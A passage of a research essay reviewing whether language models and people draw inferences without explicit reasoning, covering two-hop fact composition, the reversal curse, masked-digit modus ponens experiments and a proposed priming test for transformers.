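Balesni and colleagues suspect that the intermediate answer causes the failure. A network trained on the fact that Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on the fact that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training makes the network's internal states in these two cases alike, so the first lookup may end in a state that the second can't use.

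Work on small networks supports this. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) compared a network's internal state after a description of an entity with its state after the entity's own name. As the two states grew more alike during training, accuracy on two-step questions rose. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" isn't enough to get from A to C. The network also needs examples of the form "B is B", which connect B as the end of the first fact to B as the start of the second.

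Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them as parts of two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already been used as the second step of a training question, even if the first fact had only appeared alone. It always failed if the second fact had only appeared alone.

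The researchers traced this to the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, it has the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert the answer into output. They never learn to look that fact up, which the second step would require.

This may explain the Scala result. Llama's original training data probably included many sentences that referred to Scala or its creator indirectly, through something else, whereas Hay's birthplace had never been the second step in such a chain. It may also explain why moving the facts to the right layers didn't help, since the later layers learned the birthplace from sentences containing the word "Hay" rather than from the result of another lookup.

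Zhang and colleagues fixed the failure by making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the weights holding the facts were applied twice. But controlled studies usually train a network to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token, as Zhang and Chen (2026) caution in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. When they trained networks to predict every token, a standard transformer and two that reuse their layers answered almost no questions whose intermediate entity hadn't appeared in a two-step training example. Their own design did better, but its accuracy rose and then fell during training, even though it still recalled both facts.

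Karmim, Martí and colleagues found much the same pattern with ordinary English text in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts but correctly answered about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. Adding two-step statements about one group of people raised accuracy on that group to as much as 76%, but accuracy on everyone else never rose above 2%.

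Some of the 76% may be recall, since the models had read two-step statements about those people. Statements that named the friend didn't help on their own, so reading worked-out reasoning didn't teach the models to combine facts without it. The models seem to have learned to join facts only about particular people, since they would have applied a general rule to everybody.

### How the cost grows with each step

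Small transformers can learn to combine facts without writing out their reasoning when the training data is rich enough. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those they tried, that produced at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

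| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra step required ten times as many training questions, mainly because the number of possible combinations of relations grows twentyfold with each step. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four-step chains. Teaching shorter chains first also cut the number of four-step questions needed from 2 million to 100,000.

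These models succeeded where Balesni and colleagues' models failed, probably because of the training questions. Each second fact appears in about 20 possible two-step questions, and half of those were in the training data, so the network had been trained to use nearly every fact as a second step.

Longer chains also needed more layers. On a smaller version of the task, a two-layer network got 31% of two-step questions right and a three-layer one got 96%. For four-step questions, accuracy was 38% with three layers, 83% with four and 95% with five. Yao and colleagues swapped in internal activity from other questions and found that a 12-layer network looked up the people in a chain one after another, at successively higher layers.

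They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k steps:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H),

where p is the number of bits of precision (not the belief p), d is the width of the network and H is its number of attention heads. The proof assumes that where the network directs its attention doesn't depend on the person the question starts from. The bound is extremely loose. For GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, the denominator is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12, or about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't demand a second layer until a chain has more than 1.2 million steps. The experiments are far better evidence that depth matters.

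### Right answers without inference, and failures that mislead

When a test uses real facts, a model may answer a two-step question correctly without combining the two facts. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could say "the United States" because the actor and the country often appear together in its training text, or because that is a good guess about any Olympics. Balesni and colleagues call this a spurious success.

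In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a test called SOCRATES to rule out shortcuts. They removed questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training, and questions that a model might answer by guessing. The best models combined the facts without written reasoning 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The models also formed an internal representation of the intermediate answer more often in the kinds of question they did well on. A use rate could therefore depend heavily on whether the items involve places or dates, so a tester should report results for each kind separately.

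Newer models do better with numbers. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions that nobody is likely to have written about, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
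| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The figures for Opus and Gemini come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300. Without the counting, Gemini got only 46% of the two-step questions right. The counting is unrelated to the question, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. It doesn't add layers, so it can't directly help when two facts are in the wrong order.

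The Gemini result is a little uncertain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply and marked a reply wrong if it came back with reasoning, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent open models with reasoning turned off, and reports results on real-world facts for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three models combined two facts correctly every time. When they had to recall the two facts from memory, they succeeded 37% to 64% of the time, even though the researchers used only chains of facts in which the model knew every fact. With four or more facts, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. The researchers excluded chains whose ends are directly linked in the database Wikidata, but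 two names can occur together in training text without such a link, so some of the successes may reflect that association and not the combining of facts.

Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same three models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them a two-step question about birth years in seven short sentences. The best model was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A tester therefore can't blame a low use rate on memory without first measuring the ceiling rate on the same kind of item.

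The opposite error is a spurious failure, in which the set-up hides an ability the model has. The Scala experiment shows that language models can do some latent inference, but the Russ and Hay experiment alone would suggest that they can't do any. Facts from a short burst of extra training may differ from facts a model has met in thousands of contexts, so chance-level accuracy on two planted facts is poor evidence about how a model uses its ordinary beliefs.

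### Facts that run one way

A model can also fail to use a single fact when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Asked who composed the piece, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. But when the training sentences put the name first, as in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", the model almost never gave the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random one.

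GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't answer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

Models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt, so they do understand that the relation runs both ways. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled training and attributes reversal failures to the order of words in the training text. Training on "A is B" seems to teach a model to recall B from A, but the model has to learn to recall A from B separately.

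Models can get better at recalling reversed facts without learning to infer one direction from the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in. Accuracy on reversed facts about celebrities rose from near zero to 45% in one model and 86% in another, but fell to zero when they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if they were two separate memories. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a small model to 50% accuracy by changing the training data, and are more hopeful that models can learn general rules this way.

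The order of a conditional's parts also affects whether models can apply it. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions in two forms. The models gave the right answer over 80% of the time after training on "Answer *this question* with *this answer*", but less than 7% of the time after training on "Answer with *this answer* when you see *this question*". The second form is like "q if p", which means the same as "if p then q" but puts the conclusion first. A tester who trains a model on a conditional should therefore write it in both orders.

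One control checks whether a model wrongly infers p from q. A model that has learned "if p then q" only in that order may pass this control because it cannot recall p when given q, rather than because it recognises the fallacy.

### Adding the "if"

Most of these tasks chain relations and don't use conditionals ("if p, then q"). The model can combine the facts about Russ and Hay because they share a name, and it uses the result of one lookup to make the next. Modus ponens instead requires the model to match a whole statement, p, to the first half of a conditional and then accept the second half, q.

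Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) report the nearest case in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", then tested it on the conclusion that all troff are yomp. The first statement is a general conditional, since it means that if something is a glon, it is a yomp. The trained model did better than chance, but much worse than when it had the statements in its prompt.

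Even that success may come from association rather than inference. A model trained on text that pairs "troff" with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp" may assign a high probability to "All troff are yomp" just because the words are linked. Association gives wrong answers for most other forms of argument, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

A conditional version of the Russ and Hay test could use an invented museum:

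- **p:** The Ostrey Museum closes on Thursdays.
- **First conditional:** If the Ostrey Museum closes on Thursdays, its summer concert is in Velm.
- **Second conditional:** If the Ostrey Museum opens on Thursdays, its summer concert is in Sarn.
- **Question:** "Where is the Ostrey Museum's summer concert? Give only the name of the town."

The second conditional is there because the model could otherwise answer "Velm" without using p, simply because no other town ever appears with the concert. The tester puts each statement in separate documents and trains two copies of the model. Both learn both conditionals, but the second copy learns that the museum opens on Thursdays. Reading "if the museum closes on Thursdays" might itself nudge a model towards believing p, so each copy must pass the premise check. The measure is

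(rate of "Velm" in the first copy) − (rate of "Velm" in the second copy).

The score is how often the first copy says "Velm" minus how often the second does, so rates of 70% and 45% give a score of 0.25. A model that always uses p scores 1, and one that ignores p scores 0 no matter how often it says "Velm". The test needs hundreds of museums. The training data includes worked two-step questions for some of them and only the separate statements for the rest.

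The tester should also run the same items with written reasoning and, separately, with the statements in the prompt. If both scores are high and the score without reasoning is near 0, the model has the premises and can draw the conclusion, but doesn't combine the premises inside the network. The tester could then keep the planted p and replace the invented conditionals with one the model already accepts, such as that nobody can see a museum's collection on a day when it is closed. If the score then rises, the obstacle was probably the newly learned conditional, not modus ponens itself.

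## Human experiments on inference without awareness

Psychologists have tested whether people can do something like the museum task without written reasoning. A person reads "if p then q" and then sees p, and the experimenter checks whether q has come to mind. The person isn't trying to infer anything and may not have noticed p. If q comes to mind, the person may have applied modus ponens automatically, or reading the conditional may just have linked p and q in memory.

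### Association and rules

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Inferential Transitions* that fast, unconscious thinking can follow logical rules. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, unconscious system and a slow, conscious one, and some hold that the fast system works only by association while the slow one follows rules.

Association links thoughts that have been paired in the past. An experiment might lead someone to associate the thought that Donald Trump is president with the thought that the sun will one day explode, although neither supports the other. Inferring "the streets are wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" depends instead on the form of the premises, and the same inference works for any subject.

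One way to tell an inference from an association is by what changes it. If you learned that bananas are really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But if you associated Trump's presidency with the sun, learning that they are unrelated wouldn't break the association. You would have to keep encountering each thought without the other, much as a dog unlearns the link between a bell and food. Associations also tend to run in both directions, whereas modus ponens runs only from p to q.

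Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the term "bare inferential transition" for a step between thoughts that follows a logical rule built into the mind. The thinker doesn't have to know the rule or be aware that the premises support the conclusion. If the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step, they call it a "rich" inferential transition.

The rule has to depend on the form of the thoughts, not their subject. A mind that always went straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a rule about rain. A logical rule might take someone from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and would also take them from "this is a red car" to "this is a car". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore assume that thoughts have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, since a logical rule can only apply to thoughts with that kind of structure. They don't try to prove this assumption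 here, and some philosophers and psychologists reject it.

One example is Marcus, who goes through a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity. He ends up liking it more than Trevor, who wasn't hazed, likes a similar one. If Marcus were only forming associations, his bad feelings about the hazing should have made him like the fraternity less. The usual explanation is that he believes he isn't stupid, and that he would be stupid to suffer so much for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group is excellent. People who already think they are stupid don't show the effect, as expected if they lack one of the premises. This is suggestive, but psychologists have reconstructed the reasoning from its result, and other processes could produce the same feelings.

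### Whether inference requires awareness

The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a step between thoughts is an inference only if the thinker *takes* the conclusion to follow from the premises. He describes a highly strung man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", goes on to think "but there's so much suffering in the world". The first thought produces the second because of its content, but he doesn't take the second to follow from the first. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum needn't count this as an inference either, since no logical rule connects the two thoughts.

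A case from the philosopher Michael Dummett shows the difference between the two views more clearly. Someone understands every line of a mathematical proof but can't see why one line follows from those before it. Suppose that person has been drilled so thoroughly that they make the step anyway. The step isn't an inference on Boghossian's view, but it could be on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, provided that a logical rule in the person's mind produced it.

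Boghossian's condition risks an endless regress. If taking the conclusion to follow means believing that it follows, that belief looks like another premise, and the thinker would need a further belief that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set of premises. Boghossian replies that the belief is tacit, though the thinker can state it if challenged.

Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, doubts that this works, because a belief that stays in the background can't explain why a conclusion feels as if it follows at the moment we draw it. Many adults also couldn't explain why an inference with "if" or "and" is valid, and young children and animals may lack the relevant concepts.

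Shea suggests that a "feeling of reliability" accompanies inferences. People have similar feelings about their memories and about what they have just seen, and a feeling of uncertainty makes them more likely to stop and check. Having such a feeling doesn't require any concept of validity. The evidence for these feelings comes mostly from other mental processes, so the claim that they accompany inference still needs testing. Shea takes no position on whether the feeling is part of what makes something an inference, which allows for inferences that nobody notices.

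An experiment can test whether people take steps that depend on logical form when they are unaware of a premise, but it will not settle the part of this dispute that is about which steps should be called "inference".

### A digit between two masks

The first experiments on automatic inference used ordinary reading. Lea (1995) and Rader and Sloutsky (2002) put the premises into passages that people had to understand, then looked for indirect signs that readers had drawn the conclusion, such as how they did on a later memory test. The results supported the idea that people apply modus ponens automatically. But Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012) point out in *Deduction without awareness* that someone trying to understand a passage may well be reasoning on purpose, even if nobody asked them to.

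Reverberi and colleagues therefore hid one of the premises. Each trial in their first experiment went as follows:

1. A conditional, such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", appeared for 2.5 seconds. Participants had to remember it.
2. Ten random characters appeared for 83 milliseconds, then the digit 3 for 50 milliseconds, then ten more random characters for 83 milliseconds. The characters served as masks, making the digit very hard to see, and the instructions didn't mention it.
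3. A target digit, such as 8, appeared for 200 milliseconds, either immediately or after a delay of 750 milliseconds. Participants pressed a key to say whether it was odd or even.

Participants can judge whether 8 is even without reasoning about the conditional, but they should answer slightly faster if the masked 3 has already brought 8 to mind. Baseline trials used the same conditional and target but a different masked digit, such as 5, so participants could see no difference between the two kinds of trial.

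In a fifth of the trials, participants instead had to pick out the sentence they had just read. The researchers excluded the 13 of 54 students who got fewer than 90% of these trials right, because a person who forgets the conditional can't apply it. None of the remaining 41 reported noticing a digit between the masks.

The table shows the main results, using 3 and 8 as examples.

| Visible premise | Masked digit | Target | Speed compared with baseline | p-value |
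|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 3 then 8 (modus ponens) | 3 | 8 | 21 ms faster | .008 |
| If 3 then 8 (affirming the consequent) | 8 | 3 | 10 ms faster | .32 |
| If 3 then not 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 ms slower | .79 |
| If not 3 then 8 | 3 | 8 | 12 ms faster | .22 |
| If not 3 then not 8 (modus tollens) | 8 | 3 | 6 ms slower | .53 |
| 3 or 8 | 3 | 8 | 16 ms slower | .08 |

Only the modus ponens result was statistically reliable. If the masked digit had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in about 1 in 125 experiments. The researchers also tested the disjunctive syllogism, in which "there is not a 3 or there is an 8" and "there is a 3" together imply "there is an 8". People accept this inference about 80% of the time when asked, compared with 90% to 100% for modus ponens. In this experiment, it made participants 10 milliseconds slower, which could easily be chance (p = .12).

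When the target was the masked digit itself, a 3 after a masked 3, participants were 11 milliseconds faster, which was not reliable either (p = .34). It would be strange if an unseen 3 helped people judge an 8 but not a 3. However, the uncertainty on the 11-millisecond figure is about 22 milliseconds either way, so the masked digit may have helped just as much on these trials.

### How much people could see

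People may fail to report a digit that they half saw. In the second experiment, 23 new students did a shorter version of the task, and again nobody reported a digit. The researchers then told them that something would appear between the masks and asked whether it was a digit or a letter.

The 13 students with usable results were right 56% of the time. Their average sensitivity, d′, was .46, where 0 means guessing and 1 corresponds to about 69% correct for someone who doesn't favour either answer. They did slightly better than guessing when they were looking for the digit, so the speed-up in the first experiment might have come from a few trials in which participants glimpsed it.

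The third experiment tried to exclude such glimpses. After the odd-or-even task, 43 students tried to name the masked digit, choosing from ten. They were correct 21% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing, and one reached 61%. The researchers then analysed only the 18 students who had scored below 16%, a level they treated as guessing. These students were still 14 milliseconds faster on modus ponens.

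People selected for low scores may still have seen some of the digits. The naming test had 96 trials, and someone whose true accuracy was 20% would score below 16% about one time in six. The selected group averaged 10.7%, so it probably included few such people, but selecting for low scores also lowers that average.

The table gives the results of all four experiments for modus ponens and for its reverse.

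| Experiment | People analysed | Modus ponens | Affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 21 ms faster (p = .008) | 10 ms faster |
| 2 | 13 | Faster, size not given (p = .016) | No reliable difference |
| 3 | 18 | 14 ms faster (p = .016) | 4 ms faster |
| 4 | 25 | 17 ms faster (p = .035) | 5 ms slower |

The p-values for experiments 2 to 4 come from one-sided tests for a speed-up. This is defensible because the first experiment had already given reason to expect one, but the usual two-sided values would be about .03, .03 and .07. None of the follow-ups would be very convincing alone, but modus ponens was faster in all four experiments, which supports the finding.

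### Logical form or the word "if"

The digits in the conditional changed at random from trial to trial, so an association built up over many pairings can't explain these results. But reading "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" could have created a temporary link between 3 and 8. If that link worked in both directions, a masked 8 should also have sped up judgements of 3.

The evidence on this point is weaker than the paper suggests. The average speed-up across the three experiments with reported figures, weighted by number of participants, was about 18 milliseconds for modus ponens and 4 for affirming the consequent. The 14-millisecond gap is slightly less than twice its standard error, if the two effects vary independently. It probably reflects a real difference, but a single larger experiment could overturn it. Reverberi and colleagues mostly compared modus ponens with the average of many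 other kinds of trial. That difference was clearer in the first experiment (21 against 1 millisecond, p = .026) but borderline in the third (14 against 4, p = .056).

People might also form a temporary one-way link from the first digit they read to the second. The fourth experiment tested this with sentences such as "There is a 3 before the 8" and "Every 3 is together with an 8", which put the digits in the same order as the conditional. A masked 3 didn't reliably speed up responses to the 8 in either case, nor did it after "there is a 3 or there is an 8" in the first experiment. Word order alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the effect.

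However, validity isn't enough to produce a large speed-up either. "Every 3 is together with an 8" and "there is a 3" also validly imply "there is an 8", but the speed-up was only 3 milliseconds. Modus tollens and the disjunctive syllogism are valid too. These results fit badly with mental logic, which holds that the mind has built-in rules for both modus ponens and the disjunctive syllogism. They also fit badly with mental model theory, which holds that people first understand a conditional by imagining p and q together, with no direction from one to the other.

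Perhaps the word "if" in "if p, then q" simply leads readers to expect q when they meet p. Salto (2026) argues in *Logical Deductive Processes as Time Consuming Events* that such an expectation can fit the form of modus ponens without being a logical deduction. But a readiness to expect q on meeting p, whatever p and q are, is quite close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mean by a built-in rule, and the experiments can't easily distinguish the two.

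Reversing the word order might help distinguish a rule that depends only on logical form from an expectation created by reading "if" before "then". The rule should work equally well for "there is an 8 if there is a 3", while the expectation might not. The third experiment included this reversed version, which gave a speed-up of 10 milliseconds (p = .068), compared with 14 for the normal order. With 18 people, this 4-millisecond difference is very weak evidence for either explanation.

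Reverberi and colleagues suggest that people have two ways of doing modus ponens. One is fast and responds only to the form of the premises, while the other is slower and takes background knowledge into account. This would explain why people who have just read about the library's opening hours often decline to conclude that a student will study there, even if the conclusion came to mind automatically.

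### Arguments that only look valid

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on a 2011 study by Simon Handley and colleagues. People read simple modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Some valid arguments had absurd conclusions, such as "the feather is heavy". This conflict between logic and belief made judgements of believability slower and less accurate but hardly affected judgements of logic. People apparently worked out the logic even when asked only about believability.

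Later experiments seemed to find the same sensitivity in people who weren't judging arguments. In *Logic Brightens My Day*, Trippas, Handley and colleagues showed 42 students short arguments and asked them to rate, by gut feeling, how much they liked the last sentence. The students preferred valid conclusions to invalid ones about as strongly as they preferred believable arguments to unbelievable ones. In two further experiments, people rated valid conclusions as physically brighter than invalid ones.

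But all the invalid conclusions in that study contradicted the premises. In one argument, the premises were that if a child is crying, it is happy, and that a child is crying, and the conclusion was that the child is sad. Readers could dislike the conclusion because it contradicts the premises, without checking whether it follows from them. The invalid arguments also differed from the valid ones on the surface, for instance by following two positive statements with a conclusion that amounts to a negative one.

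In *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?*, Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments to separate validity from these features. They found the same preference with the original kinds of argument, but it disappeared when the valid and invalid arguments had matching surface features. They also found signs that people deliberately used the surface features to choose their ratings, so the preference may not have been an intuition.

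Ghasemi, Handley (who had led the 2011 study) and colleagues applied a similar test to judgements of believability in *Logical intuition is not really about logic* (2022). They ran three experiments with 113, 137 and 254 people. Some arguments had conclusions that were definitely valid or invalid. Other arguments had premises that left the conclusion open, but it could look strong or weak. For example, reasoning that crying children are sad, so a sad child must be crying, affirms the consequent but can sound reasonable.

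Arguments that merely looked valid interfered with judgements of believability as much as valid ones did. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that people do make quick, intuitive inferences, but that these are driven by superficial features of the argument, which happen to coincide with validity in the simplest cases. Mekik, Vivier and Markovits propose instead, in *A "logical intuition" based on semantic associations*, that the inferences depend on what the words in the argument bring to mind. They note that people respond differently to arguments of identical form, depending on what they know about the subject.

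These findings seriously weaken the argument from the 2011 study, but they don't show that quick inferences are associations. "If the premises are positive, expect a positive conclusion" is also a rule about form, and it doesn't depend on past pairing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that the mind's built-in logic may differ from textbook logic, so they could accept that some of its rules are bad. They could then still claim that people follow rules automatically, but they would have to give up the claim that modus ponens is one of those rules.

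This criticism applies less to the digit experiments because they included affirming the consequent as a control, and it produced little or no speed-up. Their results may be reconcilable with those of Ghasemi and colleagues if fallacies take longer to come to mind than valid inferences. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that early processing doesn't trigger fallacies, although later, explicit reasoning might. People who read a whole argument in plain view have time for both kinds of processing.

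### Whether the result would replicate

No other research group appears to have published a direct replication of the modus ponens result. Reverberi, Burigo and Cherubini (2009) reported the same effect, but all three also co-wrote the 2012 paper.

The most relevant replication is of *Unconscious addition* (Ric and Muller, 2012). The original study showed people a masked instruction, such as "add", followed by a masked pair of digits, such as 2 and 3. People then responded faster to a visible 5, but only after the instruction to add. If this was right, people could follow an instruction to add two numbers without consciously seeing the instruction or the numbers.

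In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (2024), Tal and Mudrik repeated the study with three times as many trials. Other researchers reviewed their methods before they collected any data. In the first experiment, they adjusted the contrast of the masked items for each person and asked after every trial how much the person had seen. They tested 269 people and analysed data from 126, compared with 32 in the original experiment. They found no effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. In the second experiment, they dropped the contrast adjustments and the extra questions to stay closer to the original, and again found no effect.

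Tal and Mudrik excluded more than half of their participants, which could have distorted the result, so they repeated their analysis with looser criteria and got the same answer. Reverberi and colleagues kept only 18 of 43 participants, which could have distorted their result too.

The arithmetic task was much harder than the modus ponens one. People had to take in an unseen instruction, apply it to two unseen digits and hold the answer for over a second. In the modus ponens experiments, they memorised a conditional they could see, and only one digit was hidden. Tal and Mudrik cite an earlier finding by Sackur and Dehaene that people can carry out one simple operation on an unseen digit but can't chain two operations together. Applying a memorised conditional to an unseen digit is arguably one operation, so it could be possible even if unconscious addition isn't.

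Still, the failure is a reason for caution. The two original studies appeared in the same year, had similar sample sizes and reported small effects on response times. Other reports of complex unconscious thinking from around then have also been challenged. Larger studies didn't confirm that people unconsciously notice objects that don't belong in a scene. Critics have disputed a well-known claim that people can read sentences and do sums without awareness, although one repeat of the original subtraction test, with 94 people, found a weak effect.

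Researchers generally think that the effects of unseen stimuli last no more than a few hundred milliseconds, so it is also a little surprising that Reverberi and colleagues found no sign that a delay of 750 milliseconds made a difference. However, with 41 people split between the two delays, they could easily have missed an effect.

The experiment would be inexpensive to repeat. A replication with about 70 people would have a 95% chance of detecting a speed-up as large as the one in the first experiment, or it would need about 280 people if the true effect is half that size. The main question is whether modus ponens differs from affirming the consequent, so a replication should plan that comparison in advance. Testing that difference would probably require even more people.

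## Adapting the human experiments to transformers

Reverberi and colleagues tested whether an unseen digit could complete an inference that people weren't trying to make. A tester could try something similar on a language model, but a model has no reaction times, and there is no way to flash a digit too briefly for it to notice. The tester first has to decide what to substitute for "unconscious".

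### What could stand in for "unconscious"

One option is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. This is easy to do, but the usual tests of latent inference still ask the model for the conclusion. That request could prompt deliberate reasoning even if the model writes none of it out, just as a person can reason deliberately about a logic puzzle and answer in one word.

Turning reasoning off can also change how a model understands the premises. People often take "some trains are late" to mean that not all of them are, and "tea or coffee" to mean not both. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that 30 of 40 open reasoning models moved from such readings of "some" or "or" towards literal ones when they wrote out their reasoning, while four moved the other way.

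Another option is to leave the premise visible but set a task that doesn't need it. If the model still draws the conclusion, it does so automatically. This keeps an important part of the human experiment, in which judging whether 8 is even didn't require the conditional. It doesn't make the premise unconscious, though, since attention gives the network access to every earlier token.

The tester could also look for inferences that the model doesn't report, by asking it afterwards whether the premises affected its answer. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier studies that a model's explanation need not match the computation behind its answer. If the model says that the premises had no effect, it may just be giving a plausible reply. Reverberi and colleagues could check people's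 reports by asking them to identify the masked digit, but a model can always identify a digit in its prompt.

The irrelevant premise is the best of these substitutes, provided the tester takes the measurement before the model writes anything. The experiment then tests for automatic inference and leaves open whether models are ever conscious.

### A priming test for language models

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for modus ponens, so the design below is a proposal. It adapts priming, in which psychologists check whether one stimulus changes the response to a later one. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) points out that the method can't be applied directly to language models, because they have no concept of time. Researchers have measured probabilities instead.

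One early study put a related word before a sentence with a gap and measured how likely the model BERT was to fill the gap correctly. The related word made the correct answer more likely only when the sentence left the gap fairly open, and made it less likely when the sentence already pointed to the answer. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) found that the grammatical structure of earlier text also affects a model's predictions, and that this effect depends heavily on shared words and similar meanings.

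A logical version could use the digits from the human experiment:

1. Begin the prompt with "If there is a 3, there is an 8."
2. Add "There is a 3."
3. Add the start of an unrelated sentence, such as "The bus that stops outside the library is the number", and record the probability that the next token is 8.
4. Repeat with "There is a 5" in step 2.
5. Rotate the digits through all the roles, and use many different unrelated sentences.

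The measure is

log P(8 | conditional, "There is a 3", bus sentence) − log P(8 | conditional, "There is a 5", bus sentence).

If 8 has a probability of 12% after the 3 and 10% after the 5, the difference in log probability is ln(0.12 / 0.10) ≈ 0.18. The bus sentence leaves the number open, in line with the BERT result. The tester should also run both prompts without the conditional and subtract any difference that remains, since a 3 might make an 8 more likely for reasons unrelated to the inference.

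In a separate prompt, the tester replaces the bus sentence with the direct question "What else is there?" If the model can't answer "an 8", it is unlikely to come up with that answer without being asked.

### How copying could imitate inference

A rise in the probability of 8 would not be enough to show that the model used modus ponens, because transformers are very good at copying. Attention is the work of many small units called attention heads, and some of these, known as induction heads, continue a sequence that has appeared before. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes the mechanism. Suppose that a text has mentioned Harry Potter once and has just reached "Harry" again:

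1. When the network read the name the first time, an earlier head stored at "Potter" the information that "Harry" came just before it.
2. At the second "Harry", an induction head looks for a token that followed "Harry", and finds "Potter".
3. The head raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

When the 3 appears again after the conditional "If there is a 3, there is an 8", induction heads make a comma more likely to come next, and if the text continues in the same way, they favour each word up to the 8. They would do much the same after "There is a 3, or there is an 8" or "If there is a 3, there is not an 8", because they depend on the order of the tokens and not on what "if", "or" and "not" mean.

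The bus sentence makes this kind of copying harder because it interrupts the sequence, but it may not prevent looser copying, in which the preceding words don't have to match. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared a model's copying heads with a simple rule that looks at a token's earlier occurrences and picks the one whose preceding words best match the current ones. The heads and the rule agreed only about half the time. When they disagreed and the heads were right, the words before the occurrence the heads picked usually didn't match at all.

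In the nearest published experiment, copying produces what looks like valid reasoning. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes a hypothetical model with only two mechanisms, which is given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The first mechanism finds the names in the text, suppresses any that is repeated, and outputs the other, "Sam". The second, an induction head, then adds "made dinner", the words that followed "Sam" earlier. The conclusion is valid, but neither mechanism checks whether it follows from the premises.

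If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same two mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which affirms the consequent. Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models (models without assistant training). Most models completed most prompts as predicted, whether or not the conclusion was valid. A few produced the predicted sentences less often, mostly because they garbled them, for example by changing the tense.

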